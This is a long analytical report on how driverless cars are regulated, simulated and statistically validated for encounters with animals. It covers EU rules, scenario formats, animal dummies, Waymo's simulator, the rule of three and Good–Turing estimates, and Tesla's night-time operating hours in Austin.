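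The guidance was due to go before the UN's working party in September 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026). The group behind the regulation has asked for authority to keep drafting amendments, so the wording could still change.

### The EU regulation

Since 2022, EU rules have covered driverless vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area or along a set route, as well as automated valet parking. The rules include an example table to help manufacturers derive scenarios, which lists four situations for animals: "Static in lane", "Moving into/out of lane", static or moving in the adjacent lane, and static or moving on the shoulder. A second table, which matches events with responses, such as yielding or slowing down for a pedestrian who crosses the road, has no row for animals.

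The list of things a car must detect doesn't name animals either. It includes pedestrians, wheelchair users and "obstacles (e.g. debris, lost cargo)", but is explicitly not exhaustive.

The requirements for people are much more exact. On urban and rural roads, the car must avoid an unobstructed pedestrian who crosses at up to 5 km/h, and a cyclist at up to 15 km/h, when it is driving at up to 60 km/h. If something hides the person until late, the car must still cut its speed at impact by at least 20 km/h. For people who step or ride into its lane, the regulation also gives a minimum time to collision above which the car has to avoid them. For most vehicles the published values fit

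time to collision = v / (2 × 6) + 0.25 seconds

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and 6 is the assumed braking. At 60 km/h this comes to 1.64 seconds, or about 27 metres. An approval authority could apply the same figure to a deer, and it would be a demanding test, but the regulation doesn't tell it to.

The minimum set of track tests includes cars, motorcycles, pedestrians, cyclists and objects the car can't drive over, such as a dustbin, a fallen bicycle or a ball. An authority may add scenarios that belong to the car's operational design domain (ODD), so a Finnish authority could add one with a reindeer. Otherwise, a car could pass every test without encountering anything shaped like an animal.

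One of the tests could even discourage hard braking for small animals. To limit false alarms, the car must show that it doesn't brake harder than 5 metres per second squared for a "passable object", such as a manhole lid or a small branch. The regulation defines this as an object that the car can roll over without putting the people inside it, or "other road users", in unreasonable danger. The drafters probably didn't mean to include animals, but read literally, this definition covers a hedgehog, and probably a cat, unless animals count as road users.

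The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added detailed requirements for valet parking in March 2026. Before the car sets off, testers place the "smallest relevant object" around it and check that the car does not move. The regulation defines this object as the smallest vulnerable road user the system can detect and lets the manufacturer specify it, so the test may not show whether the car would detect a cat beside a wheel. The regulation does mention animals in its rule for systems that must drive empty, which may operate only when "no person or animal is located inside the vehicle".

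Euro NCAP, which rates new cars for European buyers, tests automatic braking with dummy cars, motorcyclists, cyclists and pedestrians, including a child, but not with dummy animals. Its ratings mostly concern driver assistance, but the EU regulation suggests its scenarios as guidance for pedestrian and cyclist tests of driverless vehicles.

### A moose filed as a pedestrian

ASAM OpenSCENARIO, maintained by an industry standards body, is a common machine-readable format for simulator scenarios. Its XML version has entities for vehicles, pedestrians and miscellaneous objects, and it represents an animal as a pedestrian whose category is "animal". The file specifies the animal's mass, the dimensions of its bounding box and usually a 3D model.

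Treating animals as pedestrians is mostly harmless, since a scenario can still send a 400-kilogram "pedestrian" across the road at 10 metres per second. But the format's standard pedestrian animations, such as walking, sitting and using a phone, don't include grazing or hopping, so the simulator or the developer has to supply those. Otherwise, a kangaroo will glide along the ground. A newer version of the standard, OpenSCENARIO DSL, gives animals their own type, alongside vehicles and people.

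### Dummies

The best-known animal dummy is a moose that Magnus Gens built from rubber plates for his master's thesis in 2001, working with the Swedish road research institute VTI and Saab. He won an Ig Nobel Prize for it in 2022. The dummy is designed to damage a car as a real moose would, so that engineers can strengthen the roof and windscreen. It has roughly the right weight and stiffness but doesn't look much like a moose, so it is no use for testing whether a camera recognises one.

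Detection tests need a dummy that is soft and light, so that it doesn't wreck the car if the car hits it, and that looks like the real animal to every sensor. The EU regulation requires stand-ins to match what they represent in the characteristics that matter to the sensors. For pedestrians, an ISO standard specifies how the dummy should reflect radar and infrared light, and the dummies Euro NCAP uses have moving legs because radar picks up their motion. Building an equivalent moose dummy would require measuring live moose from many angles, which could be done safely from a parked car at a wildlife park. Testers could then run the same detector on the live moose and the dummy and compare how confidently it detects each at various distances.

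An animal's movement is harder to copy. Testers usually pull a dummy across the road on a low platform, which keeps its feet at a constant height. A kangaroo dummy moved this way would not have revealed Volvo's problem with judging distance, and the car might have passed the test.

### Simulated animals

A simulator can test how a car responds to a moving animal, such as a hopping kangaroo, without risking injury. The EU regulation allows simulation but doesn't let it replace the minimum set of physical tests. Manufacturers also have to show that the simulator is credible by comparing its results with real-world results on measures such as detection rate, estimating the uncertainty, and adding a safety margin if needed. To do this for an animal, they would need recordings of real animals.

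Two networks performed almost equally well on simulated kangaroos that Saleh and colleagues built but very differently on real images, which shows why comparing simulated and real results matters.

Simulated animals have to behave realistically as well as look right. In what the regulation calls open-loop testing, the software responds to a recorded situation that it can't change, so a deer crosses in the same way whether the car brakes, sounds its horn or keeps going. In closed-loop testing, the simulated objects respond to the car, so the developer has to decide what a deer does when headlights come towards it. Evidence for that would have to come from films of real deer near roads. A developer could compare how often the real and simulated animals freeze, turn back or bolt, and at what distance from the car. If the simulated deer always runs straight across, the car will learn to pass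 behind it, and a real deer that turns back will be in the way.

### Images made to fool a detector

Instead of listing triggering conditions in advance, developers can have software search for them. Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Rare Failure Modes in Autonomous Vehicle Perception Systems*, started with a photograph of a vehicle, kept the vehicle's pixels and had an image generator, Stable Diffusion, paint new surroundings from a written description such as fog or autumn leaves. Generators of this kind start from random noise and refine it in steps. The researchers adjusted the noise to make the detector's errors worse. In simplified form,

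new noise = old noise + α × (change in detector error per change in noise)

where α sets the size of the adjustment. The detector failed on 6.58% of the resulting images, by missing the object, misnaming it or reporting things that weren't there. Failures were more common with low contrast, partly hidden objects and autumn foliage, which is discouraging for anyone hoping to detect a deer in October.

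The objects were a car, a lorry and a drone, so the study provides no direct evidence about animals. The method would suit animals in one respect, because the animal could come from a real photograph. But if the animal's pixels stay the same, a deer photographed in sunshine will still look sunlit when the scene around it is changed to night. It may also lack a proper shadow, and MonoDepth, a network that estimates distance, detected a pasted dog only when it had one. A detector might fail on such an image for reasons that would never arise on a road.

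Zarei and colleagues checked the realism of the generated images by comparing them with the original photograph using standard similarity measures. Images that fooled the detector scored about the same as those that didn't, which suggests that the failures weren't just the least realistic images. However, both groups came from the same generator, and some images contained uneven road markings or unnatural objects. A better check would be to test the detector on photographs of real animals in the conditions that caused failures.

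### Waymo's elephant

In February 2026, Waymo presented the Waymo World Model, a simulator that can generate a whole drive from a written prompt (Waymo, 2026). Its examples include encounters with an elephant, a lion, a Texas longhorn and a pedestrian dressed as a T. rex. The simulator builds on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large collection of videos, so it can produce animals that Waymo's cars have never recorded. It outputs both lidar data and camera images, and engineers can change the time of day, the weather or the car's path.

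This solves much of the problem of scenarios that nobody has written. An engineer can type "moose" or "moose at dusk in snow" without building a 3D model. The company hasn't published any measurement of how closely the simulated animals match real ones.

The simulated lidar data need the most scrutiny. Genie 3 learned about elephants from ordinary video, and Waymo then trained the new model to turn that knowledge into lidar readings. If no Waymo car has ever scanned an elephant, the model must extrapolate the laser points from how other things reflect light. The points may be accurate, but a convincing picture isn't evidence that they are, because people are much better at judging whether an elephant looks right than whether its point cloud is right.

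There is a similar doubt about how simulated animals move. People tend to film animals in daylight, close up and in full view. Videos of a deer bolting into headlights 60 metres away are much rarer, so a model trained on video may be least accurate for the encounters that matter most. Waymo describes its simulated elephant as "friendly", but a car also has to cope with aggressive ones.

Waymo can also convert dashcam videos into simulations that cover all of its sensors, which it says gives the highest degree of realism. If the video showed a real moose or kangaroo on a road, the animal's appearance and movement would at least come from a recording, but the simulation would still have to generate the lidar data and the animal's response to a different manoeuvre.

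Waymo could check some of this fairly easily. It operates in Austin, and Texas has many longhorns. The company could park a car beside a field of them, record them by day and night, and have the simulator generate the same scenes. It could then compare the number of laser points on each animal at each distance, and how early the driving software detects the real and simulated animals. A close match would be good evidence that the simulator reproduces longhorns accurately, reasonable evidence that it does so for other cattle, and weaker evidence for elephants. Simulated kangaroos would need a separate test, preferably one that includes hopping.

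## How much driving would show that rare animals are handled?

Staged or simulated moose only approximate real ones, so developers also cite how their cars have handled real animals. That record is weaker evidence than it looks, because a car can drive a very long way without meeting a moose. Fairly simple statistics give the number of encounters needed to support a claim about one species, and can also estimate how often a fleet will meet a species that is new to it.

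### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails in one of every ten encounters with deer, where failing means hitting a deer it could have avoided. It has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of getting through ten encounters without failing, so ten clean encounters are weak evidence that its failure rate is below 10%. Its chance of getting through 30 is only 4%, so 30 clean encounters would make a 10% failure rate hard to believe.

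In general, a car with failure rate p gets through n encounters with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

p ≈ 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If no failure occurs in n encounters, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. In other words, a car with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of such a clean record.

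The last column below assumes that a car meets the species once every 100,000 miles.

| Clean encounters | Failure rate is below about | Miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | 3 million |
| 300 | 1% | 30 million |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 million |

Waymo's fleet drives 3.9 million miles a week, so it would cover 30 million miles in about eight weeks. But a 1% failure rate may not be good enough, because the fleet would encounter this species 39 times a week and hit about 20 animals a year that it could have avoided. Showing a failure rate of 0.1% would take more miles than Waymo's cars have ever driven without a human driver.

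Those distances are for a single species. A car can meet deer and raccoons on the same roads, so a developer doesn't have to add up the distances for each species, and the rarest animal determines the total. Animals that live on different continents require separate driving, because a car driven in Sweden won't encounter kangaroos.

The rule also assumes that encounters are independent and resemble the ones the car will have later. Three hundred encounters with the same dog on the same corner are much weaker evidence than 300 with different dogs. If 280 of 300 failure-free encounters with deer happened in daylight, only 20 are direct evidence about driving at night, and the failure rate there could be as high as 14%. If an update changes how the software responds to animals, the count should, strictly speaking, start again. One failure raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the developer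 needs roughly 470 encounters to support the same 1%.

### Miles without a death

The best-known calculation of this kind is in *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), published by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. Self-driving cars would have to go about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. This figure comes from applying the rule of three to the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. To measure a death rate of that size to within 20%, the fleet would need 8.8 billion miles and 400 years.

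Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove their cars safe just by driving them before release. Fleets have grown a lot since 2016. At Waymo's current pace, driving 275 million miles takes about 16 months, but 8.8 billion miles would still take over 40 years.

A fleet could pass this test even if its cars hit every moose they met. Suppose they meet one every 10 million miles, and one collision in 100 kills somebody, which is a higher share than in Sweden. That adds one death per billion miles, which is less than a tenth of the rate for human drivers and would barely show in the total.

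A reasonable objection to RAND's approach is that it ignores everything about a car except its mileage. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post on a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher who had reworked the problem points out that nobody would develop a vehicle without taking many precautions first. It makes more sense to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify.

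Suppose a car fails in either 0.1% or 5% of its encounters with deer, and it then gets through 60 encounters without failing. If track tests had already made the developer 90% sure of the lower rate, the chance that the true rate is 5% falls to about 0.5%. If the developer started out undecided between the two, the chance falls only to about 5%. Good tests beforehand can therefore replace a lot of driving, but only if they justify the developer's confidence. The same researcher warns that strong claims are still hard to prove this way.

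### Estimating what nobody has met yet

The rule of three applies to a species the car has already met many times. For species it has never met, there is a method that Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed while breaking German ciphers at Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate is

chance that the next encounter is with a new species ≈ number of species seen exactly once / number of encounters

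Here are 1,000 invented encounters.

| Animal | Encounters |
|---|---|
| Deer | 520 |
| Raccoon | 210 |
| Dog | 130 |
| Cat | 70 |
| Coyote | 40 |
| Wild turkey | 21 |
| Nine other species, once each | 9 |

Nine species appear only once in the 1,000 encounters, so the chance that the next encounter brings a new one is about 9/1,000, or 0.9%. This works because in nine of the 1,000 encounters, the developer met a species that the other 999 would not have prepared them for. The next encounter should be with a new species about as often. The estimate is rough, since another thousand encounters could easily have produced five species seen only once, or 14.

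It also doesn't give the number of species not yet seen. *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026) distinguishes how much there is to discover from how much one will discover in a given time. The problem goes back to Alexander Steven Corbet, who trapped butterflies in British Malaya and wanted to know how many new species another expedition would find. A 0.9% chance that the next encounter is with a new species could come from nine unseen species that each account for 0.1% of encounters, or from 900 that each account for 0.001%. The fleet would meet most of the nine fairly soon but would take decades to meet the 900.

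The estimate depends on what counts as a kind of encounter. "Deer" appears 520 times in the table, but "deer facing the car at night in long grass" might appear once. If the developer divided the same encounters more finely and found 200 kinds that appeared only once, the estimate would rise from 0.9% to 20%. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, describe this effect in recordings from wearable motion sensors. They treat a situation as a blind spot if the data contain too few examples of it, even if they contain some. When they divided the recordings very finely, about 95% of the probability lay in situations with fewer than five examples. That figure depends heavily on how finely they divided the recordings, but they are right that merging categories can only make the gap look smaller.

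The estimate fails when the fleet moves, because it assumes that the next encounter comes from the same mix of animals as the first thousand. If the fleet in the table moves from Pennsylvania to New South Wales, the formula still gives 0.9%, because the old counts haven't changed. But on a rural road there at dusk, nearly every animal would be a kangaroo, a wallaby or a wombat, and the true figure would be close to 100%. A first winter or a first week of night driving could cause a smaller error of the same kind.

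The developer should therefore start a new count in each region. If eight of the first 20 encounters in New South Wales were with species seen only once, the estimate would be 40%, a much better warning. Local wildlife records could give a similar warning before the first car arrives.

### Have developers collected enough scenarios?

Driving researchers face the same problem with scenarios in general. In *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019) treat it like collecting football stickers, where each packet contains a random player and the collector wants to know how many packets will complete the set. They mention the kangaroo as an example of a new object that can challenge a system when added to a scenario.

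Their method starts from a list of known scenario types, such as lane changes, with the frequency of each. They add an imaginary undiscovered type with a chosen frequency, then have a computer draw scenarios at random until every type has come up. They repeat this many times to find the number of draws that completes the set 95% of the time. A developer who has collected more scenarios than that without finding such a type can be 95% confident that no undiscovered type occurs at that frequency or higher.

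The answer was about 3,000 draws for a type that makes up one in 1,000 scenarios, about 30,000 for one in 10,000, and 300,000 or slightly more for one in 100,000. These numbers again follow the rule of three. The main exception was a list that already contained known types rarer than the imaginary one, because the computer then had to wait for those to be drawn.

If a car meets some animal once every 100,000 miles on average, a developer needs about 300,000 miles of driving to be 95% sure of recording it at least once. Showing that the car fails in less than 1% of these encounters takes about 100 times as much driving, or 30 million miles.

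The method also deals with one missing type at a time. Suppose a thousand undiscovered types each make up one scenario in a million. Each is far too rare for a collection of 50,000 scenarios to rule out, but together they account for one scenario in 1,000. The Good–Turing estimate would also give about one in 1,000, since about 50 of these types would appear in the collection, nearly all exactly once, and 50 divided by 50,000 is one in 1,000. Hauer and colleagues acknowledge the method's other main limit, that collecting more data in the flatlands is unlikely to reveal what happens in the mountains.

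Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, tried the method on drone footage of German motorway traffic. They used a neural network to sort three-second scenes into categories, and varied the number of categories. To rule out a missing type with a frequency of one in 1,000, they needed 3,853 scenes with 64 categories but 29,986 with 128, because finer categories are rarer. The 9,841 scenes they used to train the network would be enough for 64 categories but far too few for 128. The required numbers are approximate because the full calculation was too large to run.

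A developer can make a collection look complete by using broad categories. A few encounters with deer would fill a single category called "animal". Roßberg and colleagues warn that overly broad categories may group unlike scenes together, and they know of no reliable way to choose the right number of categories. Their own data could not have revealed an animal however many categories they used, because each scene consisted only of the positions and speeds of up to nine vehicles.

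De Gelder, Paardekooper and colleagues (2019), in *Safety assessment of automated vehicles*, split the question into whether any class of scenario is missing, whether the data cover the variety within each class, and whether the data cover the variety in basic actions such as braking. They answered only the last. They extracted about 2,800 cases of braking from 60 hours of driving by 20 people and estimated how far the pattern in those cases was likely to be from the true one. To reach one example level of accuracy, they would need about 800 cases if they assumed that how hard people brake is unrelated to their speed, and about 28,000 if they didn't.

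That is a lot of data even for something drivers do every few minutes, and nobody has 28,000 recordings of moose. De Gelder and colleagues call the question of missing classes an "unseen species problem" and leave it for later work. *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database* (2024), which de Gelder also worked on, distinguishes between scenarios that cover everything in the driving data and scenarios that cover everything in the ODD. A developer can check only the first from the data alone.

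The problem is still open. *Defining Required and Feasible Test Coverage for Scenario-Based Validation* (2019) estimated that developers would need to simulate around ten times as many scenarios as they feasibly could. Computing power has grown since, but *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of people who test automated driving at several companies, found that testers can keep adding scenarios and still lack a reliable way to tell when they have enough.

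### The heavy tail

In *Software Risk and Autonomy* (2018), Philip Koopman, an engineer who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, argues that finding and fixing rare problems one by one may hardly improve a car. He imagines two cars that each drive a billion test miles and have an unsafe surprise once every million miles on average.

| | First car | Second car |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
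| Miles between surprises of one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Share of kinds seen in testing | Practically all | 1% |
| Miles between surprises after fixing those seen | Very many, with luck | 1.01 million |

The first car meets each kind of surprise about ten times, so its developer can fix them all. The second car also meets about 1,000 surprises in testing, but nearly every one is of a different kind. After the developer fixes them all, 99,000 kinds remain unfixed, and the car is only 1% better.

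The second car's long tail is what statisticians call a heavy tail. Koopman's example is deliberately extreme, because it makes every kind of surprise equally rare. On real roads some surprises are much more common than others, so early fixes help a lot and later ones help less and less. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) concludes that it may cost too much to find enough of the unknown hazards to be highly confident that a car is safe enough, even if all the evidence so far suggests it is.

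A developer can use Good–Turing to tell which of Koopman's cars it has. About 990 of the second car's 1,000 surprises would be of kinds seen only once, so the chance that the next surprise is new is about 99%. For the first car, that chance is close to zero. The two cars have identical crash rates at this point, so the developer can tell them apart only by counting repeats.

Training makes the problem worse. It usually reduces a model's average error, and according to Mobileye's *Driving the Long Tail*, a failure with a tiny probability adds only a tiny amount to that average. If one training example in a million shows a wombat, the network can get every wombat wrong and its average error will barely rise. Koopman writes in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that retraining on a known problem may not work. He cites a March 2026 news report about a school district that tried without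 success to help train Waymos to stop for school buses.

Many surprises are also new combinations of familiar things. Koopman once saw a person at the side of the road and a dog in the middle of it. He slowed down because something seemed odd, then noticed that the dog was standing on its hind legs, straining against a cable leash he couldn't see. If he had driven between them, he would have caught the leash. A self-driving car that recognised both the person and the dog perfectly could still have driven through the gap.

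Koopman thinks developers have to catch enough of these cases for people to accept the remaining risk, but not all of them. For now he sees remote human assistants as essential, though he notes that an assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene. That is far too slow to avoid hitting a deer. It might have been fast enough for KitKat, who spent about 25 seconds under the Waymo, but only if the car had detected that it needed help and requested it.

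### Do rare animals share features?

Koopman's second example only works if fixing one surprise doesn't help with the others. A forum post, *What's Hard About Long Tails?*, states this assumption outright, describing each rare problem as different in kind, so that "patching one won't fix the others". This seems too pessimistic for animals. An elk looks much like a large deer. Most animals a car could hit are solid, stand on legs and can start moving without warning, so a car that learns to slow down for one should handle the next somewhat better.

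Sharing of this kind could change the result greatly. Suppose the second car's 100,000 surprises fall into 100 families of 1,000 each. Each surprise would still turn up only once every 100 billion miles, but each family would turn up once every 100 million, so a billion miles of testing would include about ten examples from each family. If a fix for one member always worked for the whole family, the second car would do as well as the first. If each fix worked for only half the family, the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles, which is useful but still leaves a ceiling. In the abstract of *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), Koopman accepts that generalising from road data to classes of unusual situations will help, but he doubts that it will be enough.

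Sharing would also let a developer pool encounters. Sixty clean encounters with each of five kinds of deer would count as 300 with deer in general. But pooling can hide how little is known about one kind of animal. If 297 of 300 clean encounters were with deer and three were with kangaroos, the pooled failure rate is below 1%, while the three kangaroo encounters alone can't rule out a failure rate of 60%. The developer has to show that results with deer also apply to kangaroos.

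The evidence so far is mixed on whether a driving system that handles one species will handle another. The camera-trap model that mistook horses for cows still recognised a large animal, and a car could respond sensibly to that. But Volvo's work on moose did not prepare its system for an animal that leaves the ground. Nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of how well a driving system's performance carries over between species.

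It wouldn't be hard to measure how well a car handles a species missing from its training data. A developer could train the software on every animal in its collection except one, then record how often the car misses the excluded species and how early it brakes for it. Training a second version with that species included would show how much the exclusion worsened performance. Repeating this for 20 species would show whether the effect is generally small and whether size, shape and gait predict it. The developer should write down its predictions first, because almost any result seems easy to explain afterwards.

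The excluded animals would have to include awkward ones such as kangaroos, wombats and cassowaries, because success on roe deer after training on white-tailed deer proves little. They would also have to be missing from any general photo collection used to train the network, or they wouldn't really be new to the software. Each species would need about 300 independent recordings to support a claim that the miss rate is below 1%. For 20 species that is 6,000 recordings, many of which a developer could make in wildlife parks.

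A second experiment would test Koopman's assumption directly. The developer would find a fault in how the car handles one species, such as late braking for deer in long grass, fix it using only recordings of deer, and then measure how much the car improves with sheep, kangaroos and wild boar in the same grass. If most of the improvement carries over, fixing problems one by one can achieve far more than his second example suggests.

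## What can a regulator accept as proof for animals the system was never trained on?

Suppose a company wants to run robotaxis in Far North Queensland but has never trained its software on cassowaries, which are black and can stand as tall as a person. Nobody seems to have measured how well a driving system handles a species missing from its training, so the regulator has no results to consult. It could set a requirement that doesn't mention species, limit where and when the cars drive, rely on the company's overall crash record, or let the cars start operating and require the company to report and fix problems.

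### Avoiding anything above a certain size

A regulator could require the car to avoid any object over 30 centimetres tall, whatever its class, if the object is in plain view far enough ahead for the car to stop. The EU regulation partly does this by including tests with objects that cars can't drive over.

The faster the car is moving, the farther ahead it must detect the object. In the first deer example, the car needs 24 metres to stop from 54 km/h and 57 metres from 90 km/h. To a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a 30-centimetre object is about 12 pixels tall at 24 metres and 5 at 57 metres. A company whose software can't detect something 5 pixels tall could still comply by making its cars drive more slowly, and the regulator wouldn't have to specify which sensors to fit.

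A regulator could test compliance by building 300 objects of random shape, size, colour and material that the company has not seen. If the car stopped for all of them, the rule of three would give an upper bound of about 1% on its failure rate, but only for objects like those in the collection. The regulator would still need a reason to think that a cassowary is like them. Pale, stationary boxes would provide very little reason to think so, but dark shapes on thin legs, some of them moving, would provide more.

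The tests would lose much of their value once companies knew the objects and trained on them, so the authority would have to keep making new ones. A 30-centimetre limit also leaves out most cats. The rule covers only animals "in plain view", so it excuses any collision with an animal that appears late and gives companies no reason to make their cars slow down beside a hedge.

A car could also pass by braking for everything, so the rule needs a limit on false alarms too, though it is hard to say how strict that limit should be. Reuters reported in *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) that NHTSA closed the investigation in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard. But Popa (2026), in *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, describes two deaths in crashes where Teslas on driver assistance were stopped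 in live traffic lanes. Tesla redacted the reasons from the public reports, so readers can't tell whether either car had stopped for something that wasn't there.

### Tesla's closing time in Austin

A company can also keep its cars away from the hazard by narrowing the ODD. For an unlisted animal, it would have to show that the animal is hardly ever on the roads at the hours the ODD still allows, or that the cars drive slowly enough there to stop for anything.

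On 3 October 2026 Elon Musk announced that Tesla's driverless robotaxis in Austin would run until 11 pm instead of 10 pm. He said the main problem Tesla was working on was how to avoid running over pets that are hard to see at night, or "literally trying to avoid grey kittens on grey tarmac in the dark". Popa (2026), in *Musk says Tesla's robotaxis still cannot reliably see pets at night*, points out that the service had run until midnight when it opened.

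| Date | Closing time in Austin |
|---|---|
| June 2025 (launch) | Midnight |
| Early September 2026 | 10 pm |
| 3 October 2026 | 11 pm |
| By 17 October 2026 | Midnight |
| By 23 October 2026 | 1 am |
| By 1 November 2026 | 2 am |

The September time comes from *特斯拉：预计将于下月实现Robotaxi 24小时全天候运营* (IT之家, 2026), a Chinese technology site's report that Tesla's head of AI expected round-the-clock service in about a month. On a Brazilian site, *Tesla estende Cybercab até meia-noite em Austin* (Rockweew, 2026) reports the next change, to midnight, and *Tesla leva robô-táxi ao autódromo de Austin para o GP de F1* (Rockweew, 2026) reports the move to 1 am. The source for the 2 am closing time is weaker. *特斯拉无人驾驶网约车美国7城运营至凌晨2点* (奇闻风向标, 2026), a promotional post by a Chinese account, gives that time for all seven US cities with the service.

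Clock time is a poor guide to how dark it is. In early October the sun sets in Austin just after 7 pm (Tangermann, 2026, *Elon Musk Admits Why Tesla Robotaxis Can't Be Trusted at Night*), so a kitten is as hard to see at 9 pm as at midnight. The sun rises at about 7.25 am, and the service started at 6 am. Even with the 10 pm closing time, the cars drove for more than four hours between sunset and sunrise, and they were out for all of dawn and dusk, when deer are most active. By December the same schedule would include over an hour and a half more darkness in the evening.

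A late-night limit may still prevent some collisions. Of the twelve Waymo collisions listed earlier, seven happened between 10 pm and 6 am, when Tesla's September schedule would have kept the cars parked. Only two happened between 2 am and 6 am, when the November schedule would have done so. Both counts may reflect when Waymo drives most.

Limiting speed in poor light would match the hazard better. If tests showed that the car could detect a grey kitten on unlit tarmac at 25 metres, it could drive at up to 56 km/h and still stop in time, on the same braking assumptions as before. If it could detect the kitten only at 10 metres, the limit would be 32 km/h. The company could raise the limit street by street, as lighting allows.

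The bigger weakness is that Tesla set the limit itself and relaxed it four times in about a month. That October, Musk promoted an update for detecting animals at night, but Tesla doesn't seem to have published any test of how well it works. A regulator who accepted a curfew as protection for animals would need to write it into the permit and say beforehand which test results would be enough to lift it.

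### Cameras, lidar and grey kittens

Tesla's manual warns that poor light limits what the car's cameras can provide, according to IT之家's *马斯克：Robotaxi夜间运营延长至23点，正着力攻克夜间宠物识别难题* (2026). Musk still thinks cameras are enough. Potter, in *Elon Musk Says Gray Kittens Are Grounding Tesla Robotaxis At Night*, quotes him saying they "can see very well in the dark" when the AI counts photons. Ordinary image processing loses faint differences in the sensor's readings when it turns them into a picture for people. A network that receives the raw readings can use those differences.

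Basic physics gives this argument some support. Light arrives as separate photons, and the number that reaches a patch of the sensor varies randomly by about the square root of the average. How clearly a kitten stands out from the road is therefore roughly

signal-to-noise ratio = c × √(N × n)

where c is the difference in brightness between kitten and tarmac, N is the number of photons each pixel collects, and n is the number of pixels the kitten covers. A kitten 15 centimetres tall and 25 long, seen from the side at 25 metres, covers about 60 pixels. If it is 10% brighter than the road and each pixel collects 100 photons, the ratio is 7.7. Reliable detection takes a ratio of around 5, so software could find a kitten that a person would miss. With 20 photons per pixel the ratio falls to 3.5, and with 100 photons but a 2% difference it falls to 1.5.

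Photon counting helps with dim light but much less with a kitten that matches the road, which is the case Musk described. Real tarmac also has cracks, stains and repairs that differ from their surroundings by 10% or more. Software sensitive enough to detect the kitten will detect those too, and then has to tell the kitten from them by shape or movement.

Lidar and radar don't depend on that contrast. If a lidar's beams are a tenth of a degree apart, they are about 4 centimetres apart at 25 metres, so three or four rows of points would land on the kitten. Waymo's newest cars have four lidars and six radars as well as 13 cameras. Dmitri Dolgov, Waymo's co-chief executive, argues that the safety of camera-only systems "flattens out way too early" as developers add miles and training, though he has a commercial interest in Waymo's approach, as Musk does in cameras.

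Musk has given other reasons for leaving out lidar and radar. He called lidar "a fool's errand" in 2019, and in 2025 he said that both sensors make cars less safe through "sensor contention", in which they disagree with the cameras and the software has to choose between them. This does happen, and Volvo's system misjudged kangaroos even though it had a radar. But a disagreement also shows that something is wrong, and the car can slow down while the software resolves it. Cost is a weaker objection than it was, since the carmaker Rivian puts a lidar at a few hundred dollars per vehicle.

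The case for lidar is clearly stronger for grey kittens on grey tarmac than for animals in general, because lidar can't detect an animal behind a parked van and didn't help KitKat once he was under the car. A bill in New Jersey would require driverless cars to have two kinds of sensor besides cameras. A regulator could easily check that, but fitting a lidar doesn't show that the software uses it well. A test with dark, low-contrast objects at night would give Tesla a chance to show that cameras alone can detect them.

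### Fewer injuries overall

Waymo has the best case for judging a system by its overall record. It calculates that its driverless cars have had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 93% fewer that injured pedestrians. It puts the reduction in injury crashes of all kinds at 841, or about three per million miles. At Waymo's current mileage, that would be roughly 12 a week. If a regulator stopped the fleet for a year while the company proved it could handle raccoons, and people drove those miles instead, about 630 more crashes would injure someone. By the time the cat KitKat was killed in San Francisco in 2025, at least a dozen pedestrians had died in the city's traffic that year, and most of their deaths drew far less attention.

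That is a good argument against stopping the cars where they already drive, but it is much weaker evidence of how they would handle cassowaries. Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types, none of them for animals, and a cat's death doesn't count as an injury. Even animal collisions that injure people could go unnoticed in the total, because Waymo's cars could have had 841 more injury crashes, all caused by animals, and still have matched the human average.

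Teoh and colleagues, whose independent study found a similar advantage for Waymo, write that a lower crash rate than humans' doesn't by itself make a system "safe", because the human average includes drunk and distracted drivers. They also warn that the results may not apply to new locations or other companies. The number of crashes prevented is also uncertain, because many robotaxi miles are driven empty, and this extra traffic could reduce or even reverse the benefit. Nearly half of the Waymos in the more serious driverless crashes they studied had nobody inside.

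Waymo says on its website that it decides whether a system is "safe enough" through its safety case before release, and uses crash data as a check afterwards. It also says that it can't adjust its comparison with human drivers for time of day, because the figures for human mileage are annual averages. This leaves a serious gap in the evidence on animals that come out at night.

Critics want evidence for each hazard partly because an average can hide a fault that would be easy to fix. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor, said an event like KitKat's death "was 100 percent foreseeable". If the fix was to keep a stopped car from moving after something went under it, Waymo could have made that change and still prevented all 841 of those crashes. Defenders of aggregate evidence can reply that the list of hazards is endless, so a regulator who demands proof for each one will never approve anything.

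Both sides have a point, but they are mostly discussing different decisions. An overall record over hundreds of millions of miles is strong evidence for letting a fleet continue in the same cities. If the company wants to expand to Queensland, that record covers none of the animals there. Asking for evidence about the few species that are common or dangerous there wouldn't stop the fleet from preventing crashes in Phoenix.

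### Finding problems after release

If the regulator lets the cars start without such evidence, the company has to notice a problem with cassowaries early, find the cause and correct it in every car. Suppose a fleet as busy as Waymo's meets an animal once every 100,000 miles, and the software always misses it. The cars would hit 39 in the first week, and nearly 1,200 if the company took seven months to act.

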